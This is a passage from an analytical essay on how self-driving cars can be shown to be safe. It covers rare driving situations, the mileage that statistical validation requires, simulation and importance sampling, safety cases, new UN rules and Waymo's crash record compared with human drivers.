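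Dahlström reports that Tesla dropped radar from its cars partly because radar conflicted with the cameras too often. A car that brakes when either source reports danger misses fewer hazards, but it also brakes for both sources' false alarms. If each source raises a false alarm on 0.1% of approaches, the car would stop needlessly on about 0.2%. Requiring both to agree would cut the false alarms, but the car would then miss any hazard that either source missed. Dahlström replies that radar measures distance directly and does well where cameras do badly, and notes that Tesla released no data for independent review.

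Only cameras can detect the colour of a traffic light, so in Mobileye's design neither the second subsystem nor a map can check it independently.

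## Why rare situations are the bottleneck and how much driving validation takes

If neither a map nor a second sensor can check the camera's reading of a red light, a company has to show that the camera system almost never gets it wrong. That takes a lot of driving, and rare situations take far more, because the car so seldom meets one. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) says that self-driving cars have recently shown their limits in unusual or uncertain scenarios. The wider argument, that rare situations are holding back the whole technology, runs:

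1. Self-driving cars already handle ordinary driving well.
2. Most of their remaining failures come from a great many kinds of situation, each of them rare.
3. Each kind supplies little data, and fixing it removes only a small part of the total risk.
4. So the better a car gets, the more slowly it learns and the longer it takes to prove that it has improved.

Self-driving cars have handled ordinary driving for some time. Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work until 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that an early Waymo car had given him a perfect drive around Palo Alto in about 2014. He thought then that the technology was very close, but in 2025 he said it was still nowhere near done. It is less certain that the remaining failures happen in rare situations, since Tech Brew (2026) points out that some robotaxi failures, such as those around school buses, happen in fairly common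 ones.

### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the slow work of making a system more reliable a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine cuts failures by a factor of ten. He says every nine takes the same amount of work, and that Tesla got through two or three in his five years there.

A reliability percentage means little without a unit, such as miles driven. Russell Ong of iMerit, which labels rare driving scenes for its clients, told Tech Brew that traditional carmakers had learned the reliability they needed was closer to 99.997% than to 99.9%. Counted per mile, 99.997% is one failure every 33,000 miles. That rate might be acceptable for clumsy lane changes but not for collisions. Human drivers in the United States complete nearly 99.999999% of miles without a death.

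The table assumes a fleet that drives 5 million miles a week and shows what happens as its software improves. The last column uses a RAND Corporation formula, which I explain below.

| Average miles per failure | Failures the fleet has each week | Failure-free miles needed to show this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 5 | 3 million |
| 10 million | 1 every two weeks | 30 million |
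| 100 million | 1 every 20 weeks | 300 million |

Each added nine of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, leaves developers with a tenth as many failures per mile to learn from, and they need ten times as many miles to demonstrate the improvement. A larger fleet helps with both, but it has to grow tenfold for each nine to keep the work from taking longer.

Karpathy's rule comes from his experience on one project, and it may be optimistic. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, error in the planned path fell so slowly as data grew that cutting it tenfold would take about 200,000 times as many examples. Path error isn't the same as failure rate, so the comparison is rough. But if each nine took Tesla the same effort, most of the gain probably came from better networks and better-chosen examples rather than from the volume of driving.

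Patel's objection, the best one raised, was that newer models may handle many rare situations without training on them specifically. A model with some common sense can understand a person waving traffic down the road even if it never trained on that scene. Karpathy wasn't sure how far this ability went and said that today's language models still had many gaps. The modest gains from written reasoning in Seo and Joa's driving tests suggest that he was right to be cautious.

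### A hundred surprises or a hundred thousand

Whether validation ever ends depends on how many kinds of rare situation there are. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two hypothetical cases that differ only in the number of kinds. In both, a car meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles on average, and its developers test it for a billion miles.

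| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen during the test | All, about 10 times each | About 1%, nearly all of them once |
| Miles per surprise once developers fix every kind seen | Almost unlimited | 1.01 million |

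The two cars have the same safety record during the test. The developers can fix nearly everything on the short list, but fixing about 1,000 separate problems on the long list makes that car only 1% better. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make a car with the long list acceptably safe.

Rare conditions can combine to produce a hundred thousand kinds of situation. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which builds simulations from dashcam videos, lists rare objects, rare road layouts, rare behaviour and rare weather or light, and notes that these often occur together. Suppose there are 100 of each, and a car meets each one once per 100,000 miles. There are 60,000 ways to pair two from different groups. If they occur independently, the car meets any particular pair in the same mile only once per 10 billion miles, but it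 meets some pair about once every 170,000 miles. A fleet driving 5 million miles a week would meet about 30 pairs a week, almost all of them new. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) treats this growth in combinations and the rarity of dangerous events as separate obstacles that self-driving car testing faces at the same time.

Rare situations can be made up of common things. Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a pedestrian resting a hand on the post of a stop sign, and a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop for both, but it can drive on once the pedestrian has let go and crossed, whereas it has to wait for the worker to turn the sign round. Koopman adds that an HD map might help to tell the two situations apart, presumably because it would show whether a permanent sign belongs there.

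There is some evidence that faults can be spread this thinly, though it comes from ordinary software. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing those faults did little to improve reliability. Finding many bugs is therefore poor evidence that a car has become much safer.

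Koopman assumes in his arithmetic that each fix removes only one kind of surprise, but a fix to a learned model may remove several. If each of the 1,000 fixes on the long list also removed 49 related kinds, with no overlap, half of the 100,000 kinds would be gone and the car would go 2 million miles between surprises. That is a much larger improvement than removing one kind per fix, but it is still only about a third of a nine. Koopman also warns in his 2026 essay that retraining may not remove even the kind of surprise it was meant for.

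### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the essential problem is how rarely dangerous events occur, rather than how many kinds there are. Because these events are so rare and driving involves so many variables, most of the data contains almost no information about them. According to the paper, ordinary examples often outnumber dangerous ones by more than a million to one, while the usual methods for rebalancing training data can handle about a thousand to one. The shortage gets worse as a car becomes safer, because it has fewer dangerous events to learn from.

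They support this with a theorem about training. At each step, training software takes a batch of examples, works out how each one would change the network's weights, and applies the average of those changes. Suppose that one example in 10^r is safety-critical, and that the changes from all the ordinary examples cancel out on average. The ordinary examples then add noise to the average without helping the network learn about danger. Liu and Feng show that

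variance using all examples ≥ 10^r × variance with the ordinary examples' changes set to zero

Variance measures how much the average changes from one batch to the next. If one example in 10,000 is critical, r is 4 and the ordinary examples make the variance at least 10,000 times as large. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so undoing that increase would take a batch at least 10,000 times as large.

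The theorem also assumes that ordinary examples produce changes to the network about as large as critical ones do. Liu and Feng say this is most realistic at the start of training. A network that already handles ordinary driving gets only small corrections from it, so the true factor is probably much lower for a mature system. One remedy that follows from the theorem is to pick out the critical examples and train on those, as Tesla's triggers attempt to do. But filtering removes only the noise. If a company has 10 million examples and one in 10,000 is critical, it still has only 1,000 useful examples.

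Liu and Feng are right that rarity alone makes learning hard. Even with Koopman's short list, each surprise appears only about ten times in a billion miles of driving. The length of the list still matters, because it determines whether developers can ever finish working through it.

### How many miles without a death

Proving that a car is safe suffers from the same shortage. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, worked out how many miles a company would have to drive to show that its cars were as safe as human drivers. They started with the simplest case, a test in which nothing goes wrong:

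1. Let R be the chance that the car gets through one mile without a failure.
2. If every mile is alike and independent of the others, its chance of getting through n miles without a failure is R^n.
3. The company wants a test so long that a car no better than R would probably have failed by the end. For 95% confidence, C = 0.95, R^n must be no more than 1 − C, or 5%.
4. Solving R^n = 1 − C for n gives

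n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so R is 0.9999999891 and n comes to about 275 million miles. There is a handy shortcut for small failure rates. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so at 95% confidence

n ≈ 3 / failure rate

If one person dies during the test, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles by the same reasoning.

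A driving record with no deaths shows only that the death rate is below some limit. To estimate the rate itself, a company has to count deaths, and a count of x random events has a typical error of about √x. Estimating the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence takes (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many. Kalra and Paddock did the same calculations for injuries and crashes.

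| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

(The last row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.)

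Waymo has driven more than 200 million driverless miles, more than any figure in the injury and crash columns, so a large robotaxi fleet can measure its crash and injury rates. Its death rate is much harder to measure. A fleet driving 5 million miles a week would cover 275 million miles in just over a year, but it would need 34 years to cover 8.8 billion.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would need 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion miles. In a mailing-list discussion in December 2025, the software engineer Derek Jones called that figure "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could do it in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the question is what a company can show before it is allowed to put that many cars on the road. I think Strigini has the stronger argument. A fleet of 100,000 unproven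 cars might well settle the matter, but the estimate would be based on about 96 deaths. Tesla's customers drive 8.8 billion miles in roughly ten weeks, according to figures from its AI chief, but those miles are supervised.

No company relies on mileage alone, and simulation or other evidence gathered beforehand can reduce the number of miles it needs.

### One kind of situation at a time

The same formula works for a single kind of situation, with encounters in place of miles. Suppose a car meets a police officer directing traffic once per million miles (an invented rate). In 200 million miles it has 200 encounters. If it handles all of them correctly, its failure rate is below about 3/200, or 1.5%, at 95% confidence. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure, which would take 3 billion miles.

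| How often the situation occurs | Encounters in 200 million miles | Failure rate that zero failures rule out | Miles needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per 100,000 miles | 2,000 | Above 0.15% | 300 million |
| Once per million miles | 200 | Above 1.5% | 3 billion |
| Once per 10 million miles | 20 | Above 14% | 30 billion |
| Once per 100 million miles | 2 | Above 78% | 300 billion |

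A car that fails three out of every four times it meets the rarest situation in the table could still have a fair chance of a perfect record after 200 million miles.

How much this matters depends on how often a failure is fatal. If every failure with the police officer killed somebody, a 1.5% failure rate would mean 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles from that situation alone, more than human drivers cause in all situations together. If one failure in 100 were fatal, the situation would add about 0.015 deaths per 100 million miles.

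A company can show that its cars are safe overall without proving their safety in each kind of situation separately. The overall record includes every rare situation in proportion to how often it occurs, even kinds that nobody has thought of. This is a strength of plain mileage, which Zhao and colleagues describe more formally as random sampling of the situations a car will meet.

A situation that is rare in one city can be common in another. Suppose a car mishandles 1% of junctions with a tram line through the middle. In a city where it meets one every million miles, it will fail about once every 100 million miles, and a test of 200 million miles has about a 14% chance of recording no such failures. In a city where it meets one every 1,000 miles, it will fail about once every 100,000 miles. A company couldn't predict this from the car's overall record in the first city, so if it plans to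 expand, it needs to know how its cars do in each kind of situation.

### After a software update

RAND's formula assumes that every mile tests the same car, but developers keep changing the software. Zhao and colleagues list software updates as one reason the failure rate may not be constant, although they think a constant rate can still be a useful approximation.

Suppose a company releases a new version every six weeks and its fleet drives 5 million miles a week. Each version then covers 30 million miles. If the company counted only those miles, driving them without a death would show that the death rate is below 10 per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate. The company could never show a lower rate, because the count would restart with each version.

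Miles driven before a software update should count only partly towards validating the new version. Most updates leave most of the driving unchanged, but any differences between versions are hardest to detect in rare situations. Suppose an update makes the car fail 5% of the time in a situation that it used to handle perfectly and that occurs once per million miles. The new version encounters that situation about 30 times in six weeks. The chance that it handles all 30 without a failure is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, in which case the fault passes undetected into the next version.

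Replaying old recordings doesn't fully solve this either. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, give the example of a car that moves into a gap between two others and gets too close to one of them. A later version of the driving system that keeps larger distances might not change lanes there at all, so replaying the scene would no longer test its lane changes.

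### Kinds that nobody has met yet

Hauer and colleagues mainly wanted to know when a company can stop looking for new kinds of situation. In most of their examples, about 3,000 recorded scenes had a 95% chance of including all the known kinds plus an unknown kind that makes up 0.1% of the scenes a car drives through. For an unknown kind that makes up 0.01%, it took about 30,000. If nothing new turns up in that many scenes, they conclude with 95% confidence that the list of kinds is complete.

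On real roads something new usually does turn up, and the company then needs to know how much is still missing. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a way to estimate this at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all events seen

A test car might log 50 unusual events: 18 sets of road works, 12 animals, 9 pieces of debris, 6 emergency vehicles, 2 flooded roads, a fallen power line, a sofa and a police officer on horseback. The last three kinds each appear only once, so the chance that the next unusual event is a new kind is about 3/50, or 6%. If the car meets an unusual event every 3,000 miles, it will meet a new kind about every 50,000 miles.

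This works because we can treat each event in the log as if it came after the other 49. The power line, the sofa and the mounted officer are the only events whose kind appears just once, so 3 of the 50 events would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The next event should be new about as often.

With 50 events the estimate is very rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its average squared error is at most about 0.62 divided by the number of events. The typical error could therefore be as large as 11 percentage points for 50 events, which is more than the 6% itself, but at most about 0.35 points for 50,000.

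A company could use the estimate to find out which of Koopman's two lists it faces. After 1,000 surprises from the short list, it would have seen almost every kind several times, and the estimate would be close to zero. After 1,000 from the long list, about 990 kinds would have appeared exactly once, and the estimate would be about 99%. If the company published this number and explained how it sorts events into kinds, regulators would learn much that they can't learn from total mileage.

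A company can lower the estimate by sorting situations into broader categories. If the sofa counts as debris, the estimate in the example drops from 6% to 4%, although the road is just as strange. A car that has met a kind of situation once may also still be unable to handle it, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to kinds that a system has met fewer than some minimum number of times. Neither version measures danger, so a new kind of litter counts as much as a new kind of level crossing.

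If new kinds of rare situations keep appearing, the car has to detect when it can't handle one and slow down, stop or request help from a person. Koopman thinks robotaxis will need remote assistants for the foreseeable future. He also warns that learned models tend to be overconfident in these situations, so the car may not request help.

### Checking a map by sampling

A map helps with the features that someone can list in advance. Suppose a company wants to show that no more than 0.1% of its map entries are wrong. It picks entries at random, sends people to compare each one with the street, and uses RAND's formula with entries in place of miles:

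n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000

If all 3,000 entries are right, the error rate is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. If one is wrong, the company needs to check about 4,750 in total to support the same claim. At five minutes per entry, 3,000 checks take 250 hours, whereas showing a 0.1% failure rate with the police officer took 3 billion miles.

The sample is the same size for a city or a continent, but a 0.1% error rate means five errors in a city map with 5,000 entries and 10,000 errors in a map with 10 million. For the city map, the company might as well check every entry.

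The company should pick random approaches to junctions and look for anything missing from the map, because checking only the map's entries can't reveal a stop sign that it lacks, which is the more dangerous mistake. If one junction in 1,000 is unusual, 3,000 random checks will include only about three of them, but the company can find the unusual junctions on the map and check them all separately.

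A mapless company could use the same method by sending a test car to 3,000 randomly chosen approaches and counting how often live perception misreads the signs or lanes. The arithmetic is the same, and the test again takes little driving because somebody can list the places and go there. Nobody can list in advance where sofas will fall onto the road. The mapless company's result applies only to one version of the software in the light and weather of the test, while the map's result carries over to the next version.

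The map's result also becomes outdated, because roads change. At the rate Lambert and Hays measured in Pittsburgh, which excludes signs, another 0.1% of the map would go out of date in about three weeks. A company would have to keep sampling and correct the map faster than the city changes.

Even when a map entry is correct, only driving can test whether the car will use it properly. That takes as many miles as testing for any other equally rare failure.

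How much a map helps with rare situations depends on the share of the car's failures it prevents. If permanent features of the road caused half of the failures and the map prevented all of those, the car would drive twice as far between failures. That is less than a third of a nine, since a nine is a tenfold increase in that distance. To add a whole nine, the map would have to prevent 90% of all the car's failures.

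## Whether simulation and safety cases can stand in for driving

A company can't run a driverless fleet for hundreds of millions of miles to find out whether the fleet should be on the road. Before launch it has to rely on other evidence, mainly tests that make rare events more frequent, simulation, lists of scenarios the car must pass, and what its engineers know about the design. These can replace a lot of driving, but they work best for testing what a car does once it knows what is around it. The dispute over HD maps is about how the car gets that knowledge.

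### Making rare events more frequent

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once per 100,000 miles, and a self-driving car crashes in one of every 100 such cut-ins. (The rates are invented.) It then has one such crash per 10 million miles, and a test of a million ordinary miles would probably include none. Importance sampling gets round this:

1. Engineers make the cut-in 1,000 times more frequent in simulation, so it happens once per 100 miles.
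2. In a million simulated miles, the car meets about 10,000 cut-ins and crashes about 100 times.
3. Each crash counts as only 1/1,000 of a crash, because the simulation made it 1,000 times too likely.
4. The total is 0.1 crashes per million miles, or one per 10 million, which is the right answer.

Recording 100 such crashes at the natural rate would take a billion miles. The general rule is

weight = probability in real traffic / probability in the test

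so the engineers have to know the real probability. If cut-ins are twice as common as they think, the true crash rate is twice their estimate.

Weighting also works poorly in complicated scenes. Suppose 10 other drivers each make one choice a second for 30 seconds, and 1% of choices are unusual in real traffic but 10% are in the test. Each unusual choice has a weight of 0.1, each ordinary one 1.1, and the run's weight is the product of all 300. A typical run contains 30 unusual choices, so its weight is 0.1³⁰ × 1.1²⁷⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁹. Almost every run adds almost nothing to the estimate, which depends on a few runs that the test rarely produces. Liu and Feng report that this can make importance sampling severely inefficient, and that many methods therefore handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

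*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) proposes a remedy from the same group. The group trained simulated drivers, by trial and reward, to make dangerous moves, and removed from the training all the moments when nothing dangerous could happen. The simulated drivers behave normally until a critical moment, so most choices keep a weight of 1. If the test changes only three of the 300 choices in the example, the combined weight can't fall below 0.1³, or 1/1,000. Feng and colleagues reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

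Later work has extended the method. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the test environment to the car being tested. Moves that expose one car's weaknesses may not expose another's. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) adds a continuous measure of risk to guide the learning, since crashes alone give too little feedback.

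The speed-up applies only to events that somebody has built into the simulation. Simulating 1,000 times as many cut-ins doesn't show how a car would react to a sofa in the road. The 2023 study made other vehicles behave dangerously, and a car has to react to them in much the same way with or without an HD map. For permanent features of the road, engineers can use the same weighting without simulation. A test car can drive through unusual junctions 100 times as often as customers do, with each failure there counted as 1/100 of a failure.

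### Simulated traffic and simulated cameras

The simplest simulation replays a recorded drive with new software in control. Suppose the original car kept going at 50 km/h with another car one second behind it, but the new software brakes gently. The car behind repeats its recorded motion and hits the test car about three seconds later, although any attentive driver would have avoided the crash. In a closed-loop simulation, the other road users respond to the test car. Waymo says replay alone is insufficient, and runs tens of billions of simulated miles in which the surrounding traffic reacts.

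Simulated road users have to react realistically. Liu and Feng point out that a small error in predicting a pedestrian's path can turn a near miss into a collision or hide a real collision, so an inaccurate simulation can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is. Waymo also says that simulation might smooth over novel situations and can't replace driverless miles.

Perception is harder to simulate than traffic. Many simulations skip the sensors and give the planning software a list of objects, so engineers have to choose how often the list omits a stop sign. These simulations can show what happens if perception misses 2% of signs, but not how often perception actually misses them.

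More detailed simulators generate camera images and lidar points and feed them to the car's real perception network. But the network may react to details that hardly matter to a person, such as sensor noise, glare or the texture of leaves. If the simulator gets these slightly wrong, the network may detect a simulated stop sign more or less easily than a real one.

Developers can check this by filming 1,000 half-hidden signs and recreating the same scenes in the simulator. If the network misses 20 signs in each set, the miss rate is 2% both times. But if only two of the missed signs are the same, the simulator has predicted only two of the 20 real failures. A company can find 1,000 half-hidden signs to film, but probably not 1,000 police officers on horseback, so it can't test the simulator properly on the situations where it most needs simulation.

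Simulators built from real recordings should help. The *Risk-Field* paper cites one, AADS, as evidence that real driving data can make virtual tests more realistic.

Simulation can also hide the problem of an out-of-date HD map. If engineers build the simulated city from the same map that the car carries, the map is always right. To test an out-of-date map, they have to change the city and leave the car's map alone. That is easy, but the changes also have to resemble those that real road crews make. Lambert and Hays' detector did noticeably worse on real changes than on invented ones.

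### Lists of scenarios

A self-driving car can run a stop sign hidden by leaves even when its camera works and its software runs as its developers intended. The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards, calling its subject "safety of the intended functionality". A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a failed computer.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. The half-hidden sign was an unknown unsafe scenario for Tesla until its engineers noticed the flickering boxes. It then became a known unsafe scenario, and they could collect examples and retrain the network. To follow the standard, developers have to reduce the known unsafe scenarios by improving the design or restricting where the car drives, and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk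 is acceptably low.

A catalogue of scenarios is useful for testing known situations. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* set out one for cars that park themselves. The tester places the smallest person the system is meant to detect at up to eight positions on the car's path, including behind a curve and within a metre of the bottom of a ramp. The car has to stop each time, then continue when the path is clear. This is a sensible test for a car that moves at no more than 30 km/h in a restricted area. The approval authority can also demand extra scenarios, which implies that the list may be incomplete.

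A car that passes every test in a scenario catalogue can still be more dangerous on public roads than a human driver, because of the scenarios the catalogue leaves out. Suppose a car meets something unusual every 3,000 miles, and the catalogue covers 99% of those events. The car then meets an event outside the catalogue every 300,000 miles. If one in 100 of these kills somebody, there is a death every 30 million miles, about three times the human rate.

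Passing simulated tests can't show how many real situations the test catalogue leaves out. To estimate that, the company has to compare the catalogue with a random sample of what its cars meet on the road. By RAND's formula, showing that the catalogue covers 99% of unusual events would take a sample of 300 such events, all of them in the catalogue. At one unusual event every 3,000 miles, that is 900,000 miles of driving, which is feasible. Showing 99.99% coverage would take 30,000 events and 90 million miles.

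Permanent features are the exception, because a robotaxi company can use even an ordinary navigation map to list every junction in its area, then test the car at each one. A carmaker whose customers drive anywhere can only test a sample of junctions.

### What the engineers knew beforehand

RAND's calculation treats a car as if nobody knew anything about it before its first mile. Strigini and his colleagues think that is unrealistic, since no company would develop such a car without taking precautions. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, works out how much driving adds to a belief that the assessor can already justify. In the main example from Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, an assessor is 90% confident beforehand that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Imagine 100 designs with equally good evidence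 behind them:

1. Ninety of them meet the goal.
2. Nobody knows how dangerous the other 10 are. The method makes the most cautious assumption, which is that they are only just worse than human drivers, because such cars are the hardest to expose by driving.
3. Over 69 million miles, about half of those 10 would have a fatal crash, which leaves roughly five. Nearly all of the 90 would still have a clean record.
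4. About 94 designs now have a clean record, and about 89 of them, or 95%, meet the goal.

So 69 million miles without a death are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. RAND's method needs 275 million. If θ is the confidence beforehand, *p* the human death rate per mile and ε the goal, the distance is

miles ≈ ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (*p* − ε)

| Confidence beforehand | Miles without a death |
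|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

(The 10% and 90% rows are from Zhao and colleagues, and the other two follow from the formula.)

The method's weakness is that the argument depends on where the assessor's initial confidence came from. In the last row, an assessor who starts out 95% confident doesn't need any driving. Strigini himself says that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence one can have before it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics doesn't by itself justify less real-world driving.

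After a single death, the miles required by Zhao and colleagues' formula would rise from 69 million to about 1.6 billion, more than the 435 million required by RAND's method. The increase is so large because a design that meets the goal might be almost perfect, and if so, a death would be strong evidence that this car's design doesn't meet it.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that early confidence could come from a simple safety system that can stop the car without machine learning, because engineers can verify it by established methods. They accept that nobody can yet prove a learned system correct in this way. A safety system with an HD map can also enforce a stored stop line when live perception has missed the sign. Neither company has comparable evidence, before driving, that its car will recognise a sofa.

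The method can also carry evidence over to a new city or software version. Suppose the car has completed its 69 million miles, and the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one. The new version then needs about 19 million more miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the original test, because 90% confidence in the old version and 80% confidence in the comparison guarantee only 70% confidence in the new version.

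Stored maps probably have an advantage when something needs fixing, because an assessor can be surer that nothing else got worse after correcting a map entry than after retraining a perception system.

The savings are modest when the conditions change and the assessor's other beliefs are weaker. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a car moving from winter to summer driving. They assumed 90% confidence that summer was no worse, because difficult conditions made up 14% of the winter scenarios and 9% of the summer ones. Under that assumption, a thousand failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones. More winter driving would have added little, because it couldn't remove the 10% doubt about how the seasons compared.

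### Two safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a broad claim, such as "this car is safe to drive in Phoenix without a human", and divides it into narrower claims until each one is specific enough to test. It can combine all the kinds of evidence above. But a weak assumption can go unnoticed in a long document, and the company that writes the safety case has an interest in concluding that the system is safe.

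Much of the argument would be the same with or without an HD map, including the claims about other road users, traffic-light colours, debris and hand signals. The table shows the main differences.

| Subject | What a company without an HD map has to show | What a company with one has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent features | Perception reads them in time, even at odd junctions absent from its training data | The map matches the street and few signs are missing |
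| Changes | Retraining has not made perception worse on some roads | Map updates arrive quickly, and the car copes with changes before they do |
| Position | The car knows which road it is on | The car knows its position to within centimetres or decimetres, and detects when it doesn't |
| Conflicting evidence | The car slows down when perception is uncertain | The car responds safely when map and perception disagree |
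| Shared failures | A second network or camera does not miss the same things | The map and perception rarely fail at the same place |

The company without a map has fewer claims to support, but its perception has to be much better. In the earlier road-works example, a car with both a map and live perception ran about 181 stop signs per million approaches, although its perception missed 10,000. If the safety case allows no more than 200, perception without the map could miss only one sign in 5,000, compared with one in 100 in the example, a 50-fold improvement.

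But a car with a map needs just as long a final test as a car without one. To show that either car runs fewer than one sign in 5,000, a company needs about 15,000 randomly chosen approaches without a failure. It could do that in weeks with a few cars, then repeat the test at night, in rain and after major software updates. The car with the map is more likely to pass. If a car without one also passed, at both ordinary and unusual junctions, the strongest objection to mapless driving would be much weaker. Neither Tesla nor Wayve has published such a test.

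### What regulators ask for

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their simulations and other test environments are credible, and demonstrate that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human, and the manufacturer must monitor it after launch. The rules don't cover driver-assistance systems, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports, so they don't apply to Tesla's software while a human supervises it.

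The UN rules rely more on the safety case than on fixed tests, as the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted them said in March, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft didn't prescribe a single performance figure. This is reasonable because any one test can prove little about rare situations, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever reviews the safety case. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

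Countries are still working out the details:

- **United States.** The safety agency NHTSA asked for comments on the UN draft in January. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) lists a valid safety case among the requirements, and explains that a country can decline to adopt the rules if it gives written notice. For a UN meeting in October, the agency submitted a paper whose possible chapters include road works, remote assistance and safety cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).
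- **United Kingdom.** In May it proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the standard of a "competent and careful" human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records that they could choose between different methods.
- **China.** Its representative told the UN group in January that China's national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

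None of these accounts mentions a requirement to carry an HD map. Siddartha Khastgir, who worked on the winter and summer study, describes the UN rules as technology neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). The European parking rule explicitly lets a car use outside infrastructure, such as markers that help it find its position, or do without it. If the car relies on information from outside the vehicle, that information has to be available, compatible and secure while the car is driving. This would probably apply to a map that the car downloads as it drives, so a company using such a map would also have to prove that the map meets these conditions.

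## What the road record shows

Regulators let companies decide whether a driverless car carries an HD map, so the next evidence to consider is the record of cars already on the road. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which uses HD maps, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. In late July, Tesla, which says its cars don't depend on such maps, reported 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles, about one seven-hundredth of Waymo's total.

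### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo compares its cars with human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties, using crashes reported to the police. It leaves out freeway driving for both groups and weights the human rate towards the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. It counts every crash involving contact with one of its moving cars, whoever caused it. For injury crashes, it also raises the human rate because about 32% of them are never reported to the police.

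| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

(The crash counts follow from Waymo's percentages. The intervals are approximate and treat the human rate as exact.)

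These intervals allow for chance but not for a badly chosen human rate, so a comparison by researchers outside the company is a useful check. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, which is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas (95% interval 60% to 75%). Crashes with non-fatal injuries were 81% less frequent (68% to 89%).

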